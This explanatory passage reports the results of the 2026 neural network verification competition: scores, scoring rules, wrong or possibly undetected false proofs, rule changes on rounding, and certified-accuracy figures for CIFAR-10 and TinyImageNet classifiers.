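The annual contest grew quickly between its two most recent editions. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams, while the results for 2026 cover 13 programs. The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 cases. A program earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one, and the organisers then scaled the points so that the best program on each benchmark received 100. These were the top four programs:

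| Program | Score (maximum 2,400) | Cases solved | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors. Vibecheck uses similar techniques. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

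Simpler methods can still solve many cases. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, runs an attack and then tries linear relaxation without splitting. It solved 1,551 cases, or 46%, but also gave 14 wrong answers.

The number of wrong answers may be an underestimate, because programs have to supply the counterexamples they report but not the proofs. The organisers can detect a false proof only if someone finds a counterexample or the answer is known in advance. On a benchmark with small vision transformers, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the next best program proved 123. The benchmark's developers had removed most cases for which an attack could find a counterexample, so a false proof was unlikely to be detected. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect result needs independent confirmation.

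In the long term, the organisers want programs to supply proofs that others can check. George and colleagues' Lean checker already verifies some certificates this way.

The contest also changed its rules on rounding. In earlier years, a counterexample counted even if it violated the constraints within a small tolerance, so two programs could give opposite answers and both be right. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output satisfies its constraints only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the program that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against programs that report a proof.

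The contest score does not measure how robust the networks themselves are, but one of the benchmarks comes with such figures. Its developer trained six networks with the mixed loss described above and calls them state-of-the-art. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. A radius of 2/255 means that each colour value can change by up to two brightness steps. Before the contest, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images per network:

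| Images and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

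Raising the radius from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 lowered the standard network's ordinary accuracy by about 26 percentage points and its certified accuracy by 31 points. Even the larger radius is only about 3% of the full brightness range.

The unresolved cases make some networks hard to compare. At 2/255, the standard network is correct and robust on 66.0% to 72.6% of the images, depending on how many unresolved cases are robust. For the wide network, the range is 60.3% to 74.6%. The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide one may be more robust.
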